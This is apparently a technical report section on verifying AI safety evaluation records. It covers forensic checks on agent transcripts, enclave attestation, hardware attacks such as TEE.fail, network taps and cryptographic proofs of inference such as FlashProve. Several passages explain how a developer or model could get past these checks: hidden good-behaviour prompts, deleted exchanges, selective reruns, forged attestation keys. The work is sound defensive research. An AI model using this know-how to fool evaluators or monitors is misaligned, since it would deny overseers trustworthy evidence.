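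Lowering the rate of false alarms helps far more than raising the rate of detection. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sites fabricate data. If the test caught all 20 but also flagged 23% of the honest sites, 92% of the flagged sites would be honest. If it caught 80% of the fabricating sites but had the false alarm rate of one of Pogue and colleagues' scores, 2 in 180, it would flag 16 fabricating sites and 11 honest ones.

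Applied Clinical Trials reports that software from the company CluePoints raised nearly 30,000 signals in 786 studies, and that reviewers judged 32% of them to be real issues. Those issues included sloppy work as well as fraud, so fewer than 32% of the signals revealed fraud. According to the article, reviewers also tend not to pursue signals about unusually low variation if the values themselves look normal. If so, they are neglecting the sign of fabrication that is hardest for a careful forger to avoid.

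In the worked case, if 20 of the 2,000 transcripts are forged, a test that catches 80% of forgeries and flags 1% of genuine transcripts will flag 16 forgeries and about 20 genuine transcripts. Since more than half of the flagged transcripts are genuine, this would be a poor basis for a public accusation. It is still a good result for a screen, because the evaluator can ask for the server logs and a rerun of the 36 flagged transcripts.

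### Copied blood samples

Duplication is a stronger sign of fabrication than an odd average, because chance seldom produces long identical records. Regulators have used it as evidence against laboratories that test generic drugs. In a bioequivalence study, volunteers take the generic and the original drug at different times, and a laboratory measures how much of each is in their blood over the following hours, which gives a curve for each drug. A laboratory that needs the two drugs to match can reuse blood from a volunteer whose curves matched, or copy that volunteer's numbers and alter them slightly.

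People absorb drugs differently, so two volunteers whose drug concentration curves nearly match at every time point are suspicious, and several such pairs in one study are very hard to explain. In 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected studies by Semler, an Indian laboratory, after finding that the laboratory had substituted and manipulated volunteers' samples. In 2021, the FDA rejected studies by two more Indian companies, Panexcell and Synchron, based on inspections and its own analysis of their data. Drug makers that had relied on these laboratories had to repeat their studies elsewhere.

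The laboratories had a motive for copying that an AI developer lacks. Testing a new volunteer costs money, takes weeks, and might produce the wrong curve. An AI developer can cheaply replace a bad transcript by running the agent again.

### Data that a model invents

By 2023, the assumption that forgers are bad at imitating chance had already weakened. That year, Taloni and colleagues asked GPT-4, with its data-analysis tool, to invent a clinical trial, and it produced records for several hundred imaginary eye patients that favoured one kind of cornea transplant over another. The dataset looked convincing at a glance, but specialists who examined it for *Nature* found familiar faults. Many patients' names did not fit their recorded sex, too many ages ended in 7 or 8, and eye measurements before surgery were unrelated to those afterwards.

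GPT-4 is long out of date, and a forger who knows about these faults can ask for data without them. Most of the tests in this section are also easy to program, so a forger can run them on a generated dataset and revise it until it passes. Carlisle needed hours for some spreadsheets, but a current model could run the same checks on a forged one in minutes. Publishing a test therefore makes it less useful against forgers, though it will still find honest errors and lazy fraud.

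Fabricated transcripts are even harder for the evaluator to detect, because a model wrote the genuine ones too. A developer who wants 2,000 clean transcripts can run the claimed model with an extra instruction to behave well, then delete the instruction from the files before handing them over. The text will have all the natural variation of real runs. The developer could also use a better-behaved checkpoint, though a two-sample test of model identity might detect the difference if enough of the runs came from it.

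### Signs that may survive in transcripts

The evaluator has a better chance with the records around the text, which depend on real machines doing real work.

*Timestamps* should agree with the amount of text. At 50 tokens a second, 50,000 tokens take about 17 minutes, so a transcript with timestamps only two minutes apart for that much text needs an explanation. Within a run, longer replies should take longer, and runs that shared a busy server should slow down at the same times. *Efficacy and safety of moxifloxacin in community acquired pneumonia*, a drug study whose organisers regarded fabrication as the greatest risk to their data, used similar checks, looking for centres that enrolled several patients on one day, recruited too quickly, or reported the same pattern of visits for different patients. Some of these checks need adapting, since a harness may legitimately start 100 runs in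 the same second.

The study's organisers also looked for centres with suspiciously few missing values. In a batch of 2,000 long agent runs, some will normally crash, time out or hit a rate limit. If the records show no failures, the evaluator should ask whether the developer removed or reran the failed runs.

*Token counts* allow an exact check similar to GRIM. Suppose the model reads 12,000 tokens and writes 300, and a tool returns 1,700. At the next step, the model should read 14,000 tokens, plus a few that mark where each message begins. If someone has cut an incriminating exchange of 900 tokens from the transcript but left the recorded counts alone, the later counts will be 900 higher than the remaining text can explain. The evaluator has to know whether the harness shortens old messages or drops earlier reasoning, because either would also cause a mismatch. The evaluator also needs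 the model's tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. The check won't catch a forger who recalculates the counts after each cut.

Tool outputs are harder to invent because they have to agree with one another over hundreds of steps. If an agent creates a file of 4,812 bytes, later listings should show that size until something changes the file. A command that hashes the file should print the correct hash, which a language model inventing the output is very unlikely to get right. The evaluator can replay the commands in a fresh copy of the test environment and compare the results, allowing for values that change between runs, such as dates and process numbers. This is probably the best of these checks for detecting a transcript that a model wrote from start to finish. It can't reveal a hidden instruction in a real run, because the tool outputs are genuine.

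*Duplicated runs* are easy to search for. Two runs of a task may begin alike, but random sampling should soon make them differ. If two runs had a 90% chance of agreeing on each next token, the chance of their agreeing on 200 tokens in a row would be less than one in a billion. Long identical passages could arise innocently if the temperature is zero, the model copies out a file, or the server reuses a stored reply. If none of these applies, someone has probably copied a run.

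Experiments like O'Kelly's could measure how well these checks work on forged transcripts. The evaluator could plant forgeries among genuine runs, much as it would plant known misbehaviour to test a transcript reader. Colleagues could forge some transcripts by editing real runs and have a model write others from scratch. The forgers should know which checks to expect, since a dishonest developer could probably guess most of them.

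## Remote attestation of the machine that ran the evaluation

Forensic checks on transcripts only work if a forger makes a mistake. It would be better for the machine that runs the test to produce evidence of what software it was running at the time, signed with a key that the developer can't use. Remote attestation is designed to do this. It depends on a trusted execution environment, often called an enclave, which is a part of a computer that the processor isolates and whose memory it encrypts. This is meant to stop the machine's operator from reading or changing anything inside.

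### The roles and the exchange

The usual terms come from *RFC 9334*, a reference document from the IETF, an internet standards body. The *attester* is the device that produces the evidence, the *verifier* checks it, and the *relying party* acts on the verifier's conclusion. In the worked case, the developer's server would be the attester, the evaluator could be the verifier, and a government deciding whether to object to the model's release would be a relying party.

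Suppose the evaluator wants to know, before a test begins, that the server is running the agreed software. The exchange goes like this:

1. The evaluator sends the server a nonce, a long random number that nobody has used before.
2. The server measures its software by hashing it. Code built into the machine hashes the program that starts the operating system, that program hashes the operating system, and the operating system can hash the harness. Each layer hashes the next before starting it.
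3. The processor signs the hashes and the nonce with a private key that is supposed never to leave the chip. A certificate from the chip maker vouches for the key.
4. The evaluator checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the hashes with reference values, the published hashes of the approved software.

If everything matches, the evaluator has good evidence that a genuine chip started the approved software. The nonce stops the developer from sending an old report, but it only shows that the signature is recent. The IETF points out that the device may have collected the measurements earlier, so the evaluator can't be sure they still describe the machine.

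If the developer supplies the reference hash for a program that nobody else has seen, a match proves only that the same unknown program ran. The evaluator needs to read the source code, build the program from it and check that the build produces the same hash.

The weights need a separate step because the server normally loads them after starting. The approved software has to hash the weights as it loads them and include that hash in the signed report. The evaluator can then compare it with the hash the developer committed to before the test. This ties the outputs to one exact set of weights, which comparing samples of answers can't do.

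### What the signature leaves open

In the worked case, the developer could run the model and the harness inside an enclave. After each run, the enclave would sign the hash of the transcript together with the hashes of the weights, settings and harness. If the hardware is sound, the evaluator would know that the 2,000 transcripts came from the claimed model and that nobody had altered them. The developer and evaluator have to set this up in advance, because attestation can't be added to runs that have already finished.

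Attestation could also help the public. Readers normally have to trust the evaluator's account of records they can't see, but anyone with the chip maker's public key can check a signature. The developer could publish the signed hashes without revealing the weights or the transcripts.

Attestation alone doesn't show that the developer reported every run, because the developer could run ten batches and submit only the good runs, each with a valid signature from the enclave. The evaluator can give each run its own nonce and check which nonces are never returned. But the developer could stop a run and restart it with the same nonce, and an enclave that keeps no data after it shuts down can't detect the earlier run.

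Encryption is a partial defence against a developer restarting runs that went badly. If the enclave encrypts each transcript so that only the evaluator can read it, the developer can't tell which runs those are. This works less well for agents that use tools outside the enclave, because the developer could watch what they do there.

Attestation also does not make a record faithful. If a bug in the approved harness produces false results, the enclave will still sign them. It will also sign the reasons the model gives for its actions, whether or not they are true. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes attestation for AI systems that help score research proposals. The paper claims only that attestation can show which model, scoring rules and input produced a score, so other checks are needed to judge whether the score was fair.

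### Attestable Audits

The developer doesn't want to hand over its weights, and the evaluator doesn't want the developer to see the test questions, because the developer could train the model on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each side sends its secrets to an enclave instead of to the other.

The enclave starts from published software and creates a new public-private key pair. Its attestation covers the public key, so anyone who encrypts a file with that key knows that only this enclave, running this software, can open it. The design uses this step in three protocols.

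*Preparing the model* is optional. The developer sends the encrypted model to an enclave, which makes a smaller copy by storing each weight with fewer bits. The enclave hashes both versions, signs a statement linking the two hashes and returns the smaller copy, encrypted, to the developer. The developer can then have the smaller copy audited and deploy the original.

Schnabl and colleagues treat an audit of the small version as a valid approximation. The signature proves that one model came from the other, but not that they behave alike. In the prototype, the 4-bit model answered 51.4% of a set of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit version, although the two also had different limits on how much text they could process. An evaluator looking for rare misbehaviour would have to test how well results carry over between the two versions.

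To run the audit, the developer uploads the encrypted model to the enclave, and the evaluator uploads the encrypted test code and questions there too. The enclave hashes these files and runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither the model nor the test code can interfere with the software that measures and signs. It then publishes one overall result in a transparency log, with a signature that links the result to the model and the test.

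*Serving users* extends the evidence to deployment. A new enclave loads the model, compares its hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. A user sends an encrypted prompt and receives the answer with a signed statement that identifies the model and its audit result. If LMArena and Meta had used such a system for Llama 4 Maverick, people using the public version could have seen that the published score came from different weights. The system would also catch an honest mistake, such as deploying last month's checkpoint.

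Releasing only one result protects the developer, because hostile test code could otherwise hide pieces of the model in its output. The 400 megabytes of transcripts in the worked case could hold a tenth of a model with eight billion 4-bit weights.

But an evaluator who receives only "0 of 2,000" can't read a transcript, replay its commands or look for a faulty task. The developer could release the transcripts after inspecting the test code, or the evaluator could put an AI transcript reader inside the enclave and export only its labels and the few transcripts it flags. The evaluator would then need to test that reader with planted cases.

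### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology. They ran a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising news articles and responding to toxic messages. They compared the enclave with ordinary processors and with a GPU, the kind of chip that normally runs language models.

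| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave with 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| 4 cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| 8 cores, no enclave, same hourly price as the enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| GPU, 16-bit model, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave was therefore about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. The figure of 21.7 in the paper's introduction is the ratio between an ordinary processor and the GPU, so it leaves out the cost of the enclave.

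At these rates, generating the 100 million tokens in the worked case would cost about $5,800 in the enclave and $120 on the GPU. One enclave would take about 629 days, while one GPU would take less than six days. An evaluator could rent many enclaves at once, but a frontier model would not fit in any of them.

### Protection on current GPUs

Most of that cost came from running a language model without a GPU, which Amazon's enclaves required. Nvidia's newer GPUs can join a protected environment on the main processor. The processor and the GPU each produce an attestation, and the hardware encrypts the data between them. Schnabl and colleagues said in 2025 that this setup didn't work across several GPUs, which ruled out the largest models.

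*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares a model with 229 billion weights running on the same machine with confidential computing on and off. Turning it on reduced the number of tokens generated per second by about 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. This is far less than the overhead Schnabl and colleagues had expected for a production system on protected GPUs, which they thought could get as low as five times.

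The GPUs calculate as fast as before, but communication is slower. Each piece of work that the main processor sends to a GPU takes at least 12 microseconds longer, and encryption slows the traffic between GPUs. The loss of speed therefore depends on the job. It was about 14% when the model wrote replies of 256 tokens, but only a few per cent when it wrote 2,048. Agents that write a few hundred tokens between tool calls may lose closer to 14%.

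In one test on eight GPUs, the model produced about 2,570 tokens a second without protection and 2,450 with it. At those speeds, protection would add about half an hour to the 10.8 hours needed for the worked case, not counting time waiting for tools.

Those results come from carefully tuned software. Without tuning, the loss was often 30% to 40%. Asad and Grunseid used only one server, so they did not test models that need several. They also did not measure how long attestation takes. Both work at the company Confidential.ai, so they have some reason to want low figures.

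*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found a larger loss on a single older GPU. A small model slowed from 1,459 tokens a second to 1,239, and a larger one from 994 to 820. These are losses of 15% and 17% of normal speed, though the paper reports 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the lower speed. Secure Boot, a check on start-up software, was switched off on the test machine, so it was not a complete secure configuration. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that on another Nvidia GPU, the H200, the slowdown shrank as prompts grew longer and the server handled more requests at once.

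Speed is no longer a good reason to refuse attestation, at least for models that fit on one server. Cloud companies already offer parts of what an evaluator would need. Bicakci describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in a protected environment and publishes a list of the approved models, software and system prompts. Anthropic has also published a design for protected inference.

Actual evaluations are much rarer. Schnabl and colleagues mention that OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, used trusted execution environments for evaluation in 2023, but they consider its approach neither general nor reproducible. They liken their own design to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes requests from Apple devices, because outsiders can inspect the exact environment in both. But they tested their prototype only on a small model with public weights, and the GPU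 studies measured speed, not safety. A 2,000-run agent evaluation of an unreleased frontier model would be much more demanding.

### When the developer owns the machine

Remote attestation depends on the signing key staying inside the chip. In 2024 and 2025, researchers published several cheap attacks on trusted execution environments. SecurityWeek reported that BadRAM, disclosed in late 2024, needed $10 of equipment. The device for Battering RAM costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work. Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) puts the cost of Battering RAM and a related attack, WireTap, at $50 to $1,000. Battering RAM, WireTap and the later TEE.fail all require someone to open the server and attach a device.

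| Attack | Disclosed | Equipment | Protection defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | 2024 | $10 | AMD |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | About $50 | Intel and AMD, on servers with older memory |
| WireTap | 2025 | Up to $1,000 | Intel, on servers with older memory |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD, on servers with newer memory; Nvidia's GPU attestation |

*TEE.fail* has the most serious consequences for evaluations. In it, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used second-hand equipment to extract attestation keys from Intel servers that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. They could then sign false attestations, and they passed Nvidia's checks while running workloads without protection. In the worked case, a developer with such a key could run any model on ordinary servers and give the evaluator 2,000 valid signatures.

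The chip makers don't dispute the results, but they don't regard them as failures of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a short security notice, repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. Intel told the researchers that it couldn't repair the memory protection in current processors with an update, so a full repair will require new hardware.

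That position is reasonable for a bank that rents a server, because the cloud company has little to gain from opening the machine. It is much less reassuring in an evaluation, where the developer being tested may also have physical access to the machine. Research proposals often make the same exclusion. *PAL\*M* (2026), a system for attesting to properties of large models, assumes an adversary who controls the host computer but does not tamper with the memory or swap the GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues went further and said that memory encryption would keep physical attackers out. They published before the 2025 attacks, which make that claim too strong for the Intel and AMD systems to which they suggest extending their design.

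Attaching a device to a server's memory takes intent and physical access, so attestation still protects the record from most honest errors, such as loading the wrong checkpoint, and from employees who can change software but can't get into the server room. It also makes tampering harder for the model under test, which can't physically reach the hardware. A model skilled at hacking could look for software flaws instead. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, found that joining a protected processor to a protected GPU gives attackers more places to attack.

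### Who should hold the machine

The natural response is to run the evaluation where the developer's staff can't reach the hardware. Chuang and colleagues report that some users of trusted execution environments now check that a machine is in a secure cloud data centre, or accept only specific processors they know are in safe places. In *TEE Anchor* (2026), an organisation supplements the chip maker's certificate by vouching for the machines it runs. RFC 9334 had already described this kind of arrangement for device owners, because physical possession makes several attacks possible.

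An evaluator could keep a list of approved processors at a cloud company and reject attestations from any others. To forge a record, the developer would then need help from the cloud company's staff. This is an improvement, but some large cloud companies have invested heavily in the AI developers they serve, so the evaluator should check whether the cloud company has a stake in the developer.

The attacks can expose what an enclave holds, so moving the machine to the evaluator's own building would let a dishonest evaluator try to steal the weights, just as a dishonest developer could try to steal the test questions. A neutral site guarded by people from both sides would be safer, and seems practical for a short evaluation on one or a few servers.

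The evaluator also has to trust the chip maker, which vouches for the signing keys and could certify a false one, either by choice or because a government forced it to. Some developers are close to their suppliers. Google designs many of its own AI chips and would be vouching for its own keys if it used those chips for attestation.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that each reader can decide which attestation to believe. A forger would have to defeat every system to convince everyone. But each system would then hold both the weights and the questions, so breaking any one of them would expose both. Developers with valuable weights will probably prefer a single well-guarded machine.

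### Recorders outside the developer's control

The evaluator could instead leave the developer's servers as they are and record what goes in and out. The simplest way to do this is to run the harness on the evaluator's own computer. However, the evaluator then sees everything, which a developer may refuse if the runs involve confidential code or reasoning.

The data-centre device that Cankaya and colleagues propose avoids that problem by recording hashes of outside traffic instead of the traffic itself. It is part of a larger design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit focused on the dangers of advanced AI. Cankaya (2026) presents the design in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft in which readers are invited to find mistakes. The design is meant for a treaty between rival powers such as the United States and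 China. It avoids relying on trusted execution environments because Cankaya thinks states are unlikely to trust commercial chip makers to keep out foreign governments, or even their own.

The design separates recording from checking. A network tap, a simple device, copies the traffic on a cable, hashes it in small groups and sends only the hashes to the inspector. The operator receives the same hashes and recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap isn't leaking anything else. The operator also keeps the original data and a list of what each group of hashes represents. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random and demands the corresponding data. If the data are missing or don't match, the operator fails the check.

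For the worked case, the best place for a tap would be between the inference server and the harness, because a tap on the building's outside connection would miss any run whose traffic stayed inside. The evaluator would hold a hash of every request and reply as soon as it crossed the cable. If the developer withheld 20 runs, the evaluator would have hashes that matched none of the 2,000 transcripts, and the developer would have to explain them.

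In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya (2026) estimates that tapping a data centre's outside connections would have an upfront cost of less than 0.01% of the cost of the data centre. Tapping traffic inside the building is harder because there is much more of it. The working draft's target for the complete system is less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. An evaluator who needs to watch only a few servers for a day would have a far smaller job than a treaty inspector.

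Physical access remains a problem because whoever controls the building could run a second cable around the tap. Cankaya therefore requires cameras or guards, continuous monitoring of the cabling and occasional inspections. Some of the critical parts are much easier to inspect than the chips that attestation relies on. The component that copies the signal can be little more than two glass fibres fused together, which both sides can examine under a microscope, while there is no accepted way to prove that a complex chip contains no hidden flaw.

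Much of the system doesn't exist yet. Nobody has built hardware that removes hidden signals from network traffic and is simple enough for both sides to trust. Cankaya also leaves open how to install and power the taps securely, and what should happen after a mismatch, which could come from cheating, a software fault or a single bit flipped by a cosmic ray. An operator who knows that inspectors will excuse most mismatches as malfunctions has less reason to avoid cheating.

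A tap also can't show which weights produced a reply. If the developer answers every request with a better-behaved model, the hashes will still match. Cankaya proposes rerunning a random sample of the work inside the data centre. At least three separate groups of computers would do this, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party, and their results would have to agree before anything left the building. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a related check, which measures how well a permitted computation predicts the recorded output. The less of the output that computation leaves unexplained, the less room the operator has to smuggle out the results of undeclared work.

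## Recomputing outputs and proving them cryptographically

An evaluator with a trusted copy of the weights can rerun the model on the recorded inputs to check whether those weights produced the transcript. If the developer won't let anyone else hold the weights, it can supply a cryptographic proof that the output came from the weights it committed to. Both methods must account for the possibility that a language model produces different text when run twice on the same inputs.

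### Why a rerun can give a different answer

Most of the variation is deliberate. Suppose the model gives "list" a 50% probability of being the next token, "move" 30% and "delete" 20%. The server can lay these out in order along a line from 0 to 1, draw a random number and pick the token whose stretch contains it. A draw of 0.62 gives "move". The draws are generated from a seed, so a checker who knows the seed and the sampling method can repeat them. At a temperature of zero, the server makes no draws and always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

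Knowing the seed isn't always enough to reproduce an output, because language models normally use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds off the rest. A machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) notes that the result changes with the software routine, the order of the additions and the shape of the batch (the group of requests the server handles together).

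A server may therefore give a slightly different result because other people were using it. The difference is usually too small to change a token, but when it does change one, all later tokens can change too, because the model generates each token from the ones before it. An agent that writes 50,000 tokens has many chances to diverge, and one different command can lead to quite a different run.

Engineers can remove this variation by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch, though this usually slows it down. Solberg's system replaces floating-point numbers with whole numbers and fixes every rounding step in advance, so the same weights, prompt and seed always give the same text. The developer has to adopt one of these methods before the test. If the transcripts come from an ordinary server, the checker must allow for small differences when comparing outputs.

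### Scoring the recorded tokens

The checker can avoid most of the problem by feeding the model the recorded text and working out which token it would have chosen next at each position, rather than having it write a new reply. A mismatch at one position doesn't affect later ones, because the checker always continues from the recorded text. This is also faster than writing the reply again, since the model can process many positions at once and no tools have to run.

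If the checker has the seed, it can work out which token each draw should have produced. Rounding might shift the boundary between "list" and "move" from 0.500 to 0.501, but only a draw between those two values would then change the token. If one draw in 1,000 falls that close to a boundary, an honest run of 50,000 tokens will have about 50 mismatches, nearly all from draws close to a boundary. A different model would produce many more mismatches. If it picked the claimed model's token 90% of the time, its chance of matching 100 tokens in a row would be about one in 38,000.

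Recomputing outputs can also expose a developer who adds an instruction to behave well and later deletes it from the recorded prompt. When the outputs are recomputed without that instruction, mismatches with the recorded outputs should accumulate wherever it made a difference.

A small edit is harder to spot from a run's total number of mismatches. Suppose someone rewrites one incriminating command of 30 tokens, and half of the new tokens match the draws. The total rises from about 50 to about 65, which dozens of honest runs in a batch of 2,000 would reach by chance. But an honest run would almost never have 15 mismatches within 30 tokens, so the checker should look for clusters as well as totals.

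Without the seed, the checker can only test whether each token was reasonably likely. In the earlier example, "list" and "delete" would both pass, though one may be harmless and the other the misbehaviour in question. To settle such cases by recomputation, an evaluator has to agree with the developer beforehand that the server will use recorded seeds, preferably ones the evaluator supplies.

Even with seeds, the tolerance for rounding gives a dishonest developer some room to cheat. At each of those 50 close calls, the run could have taken the other token and still passed the check. If a run goes badly, the developer could return to one of them, take the other token and see whether the rest of the run goes better. Solberg's whole-number arithmetic would prevent this for the model's own text, though a tool might still return something different on the second attempt.

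### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

A token shows which option the model chose but little about the calculation behind it. In 2025 Ong and colleagues proposed TOPLOC, which also records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values as it runs. A checker who has the model's weights recomputes those values and compares them with the fingerprint. Solberg describes the result as approximate and statistical. DiFR, published by Karvonen and colleagues the same year, relies on rerunning the model with the same seed.

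A fingerprint alone can't show which model wrote the text. A provider could write the reply with a cheaper model and then run it through the claimed model, which would produce the right internal values for text it didn't generate. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) calls this "laundering" and counters it by also checking whether the tokens follow the sampling rule.

Checkers have to decide how much rounding error to accept. Song's design recomputes individual steps from the inputs that the server recorded for them, so small errors don't build up through the model. In tests on five models, the tolerance wrongly rejected none of the 1.85 million blocks of matrix multiplication or the 1.96 million results from other steps. When the server quantised every matrix multiplication, blocks that accounted for 68% of the computation fell outside the tolerance. This result is encouraging for detecting quantisation,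 which tests based on samples of answers often miss. But the server has to record the internal values during the run, and the evaluator in the worked case has only text.

### Who can hold the weights

To recompute an output, a checker needs the weights, the full text and ideally the seed. Song points out that customers of a closed model never have all of these. The developer does, but if it reruns the model on its own machine and reports a match, the evaluator only gets another record from the developer.

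An embedded evaluator can install its own software on a machine inside the company, so the weights need not leave the building. It can then load the weights, hash them to confirm that they match the developer's commitment, and rerun a random sample of transcripts. The evaluator has to control the machine during the check, because otherwise the developer could make the software report a match every time.

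If neither side trusts the other with the machine, several parties can repeat the computation independently, as in Cankaya's plan for three separate groups of computers. In a related method called refereed delegation, a referee settles any disagreement between the parties. The method requires a deterministic computation and at least one honest party with the weights. Anyone can be that party if the weights are published, but the developer of an unreleased frontier model has to be willing to let somebody else run it.

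The checker also needs the model's raw reasoning, because a rerun can't reproduce summarised or edited text. A successful rerun would confirm that nobody had altered the reasoning, something METR had to trust Anthropic about in 2025.

### From a calculation to a proof

A proof of inference lets someone check an output without having the weights. The party that makes the proof is the prover, here the developer, and the party that checks it is the verifier. The process has four steps:

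1. The prover commits to the weights.
2. It runs the model and keeps all the intermediate results, called the trace.
3. It expresses each step as a condition that the trace must satisfy. Additions and multiplications are already equations. For a step such as rounding, the prover can show that each pair of input and output appears in a fixed table.
4. The verifier tests the conditions at random points instead of repeating the whole calculation.

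A random test can be enough to catch a false result. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, or grids of numbers. For example, if matrix A has rows (2, 1) and (3, 4), and matrix B has rows (1, 5) and (2, 3), their product C has rows (4, 13) and (11, 27). Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the last number is 28. The verifier picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and multiplies B by them, which gives 13 and 12. Multiplying A by those gives 38 and 87. Multiplying the prover's version of C by 3 and 2 gives 38 and 89, so the verifier can tell that the claim is false.

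If the claimed product were right, multiplying it directly by the random numbers 3 and 2 would also give 38 and 87. It gives 38 and 89, so the verifier rejects it. This false claim would pass only if the second random number were zero, which is very unlikely when the verifier chooses from billions of possible numbers. The test also takes far less work than multiplying two large matrices in full.

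In a real proof, the verifier doesn't see the matrices. The prover commits to the trace, and both sides derive the random numbers by hashing that commitment. The prover can't work out the numbers first and invent a trace to fit them, because changing the trace would change the numbers. The proof can then be a file that anyone can check later without contacting the developer.

Cryptographers want such a system to have three properties. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can produce a proof that the verifier accepts. *Soundness* means that a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) explains that *zero knowledge* means the verifier learns only that the statement is true. This keeps a developer's weights secret.

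A small mistake can easily break soundness. These systems do their arithmetic like a clock, starting again from zero when they reach a large prime number. On a clock with 97 hours, 5 and 102 are the same, so a prover could replace one with the other and still satisfy an equation. Sable uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and prevents this substitution by limiting the quantities in each equation. If a designer forgot one of these limits, the system could accept false proofs.

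In 2024, South and colleagues published an early proposal to use this kind of proof for evaluations. A developer could use it to prove a result without releasing its weights. The main obstacle has been the amount of computation needed to prove anything about a large model.

### FlashProve

*AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that Anthropic had publicly committed to building a prototype of provable inference. Anthropic published the result, FlashProve, in November. Its *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as a way to detect both a provider that secretly substitutes another model and an attacker who tampers with the replies. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team worked on it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare.

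They tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, in which only some of the parts called experts process each token. Each mixture-of-experts layer uses one of 128 experts for a given token, plus another that is always active, so a token involves only about 17 billion weights. FlashProve proves the calculations of the experts that ran and proves that the model chose them correctly. It doesn't reveal which experts ran, but it doesn't hide the model's architecture.

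Preparing the commitment took about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The prover ran on one H100 GPU and 24 processor cores. Each request's proof was 18.78 megabytes. Checking it required no GPU and took 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one, so almost any evaluator could check a handful of proofs.

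Making the proofs takes much more computation. A Chinese news article on the technical report, 凤凰网's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), gives about 58 seconds for one request and 223 seconds for a batch of 24, which works out at about 110 tokens a second. Larger batches increase throughput only a little. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, cites 123 tokens a second for a batch of 64, a batch size that Anthropic's guide flags as unreliable on GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory.

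Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM, a standard program for serving models, running Maverick on eight H100s. FlashProve used about 72 times as much GPU time per batch as vLLM, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. The comparison covers only prefill, the stage in which a model reads text it already has. Prefill usually takes less GPU time per token than writing a reply, so the overhead relative to a whole conversation would probably be smaller.

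This is still a large advance. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. The system that produced it, VerInf, ran on a much smaller machine, so better methods explain only part of the difference in speed. But VerInf's proof was 93.6 gigabytes and took 17.7 hours to check, which would have made it useless to most evaluators. Anthropic calls FlashProve "intermediate progress", which seems fair.

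### How much of a reply one proof covers

The figure of 110 tokens a second counts all 1,024 tokens in each request, most of which the model only read. By default, each proof checks one output token, the first after the prompt. It establishes that the whole-number version of the committed model gave that token a higher score than any other. A batch of 24 proofs therefore checks 24 output tokens in 223 seconds, or about one every nine seconds.

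FlashProve can also check every token of a stored reply, and in Anthropic's tests this took no measurable extra time. The speed was about 39 reply tokens a second. But Solberg notes that this option uses a looser criterion than requiring the top-rated token each time. An evaluator should find out how loose it is, since a criterion that accepts the second- or third-rated token may also accept a forged command.

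FlashProve does not check sampling, which is a serious limitation for evaluations that run the same task many times. Under greedy decoding, 80 runs that start from one prompt should all begin with the same reply and stay identical unless a tool returns something different. The bound of one run in 670 depends on 2,000 independent runs, and the evaluator could no longer assume independence. The evaluator could vary the details of each task instead, but that would measure how the model's top choice changes between tasks rather than how often sampling leads it to misbehave.

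The limit of 1,024 tokens is just as restrictive. In the worked case, a token near the end of a run depends on tens of thousands of earlier ones. Splitting the transcript into short pieces wouldn't help, because a model that had seen only the last 1,024 tokens might have produced different output. FlashProve could cover at most the first 2% of each run's output, and often less, because the prompt uses up part of the limit.

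### What the Lean proofs establish

Anthropic used its model Claude to help build FlashProve. Claude's design choices can be hard to audit, so the team stated and proved the protocol's main guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. These guarantees are completeness, soundness and zero knowledge.

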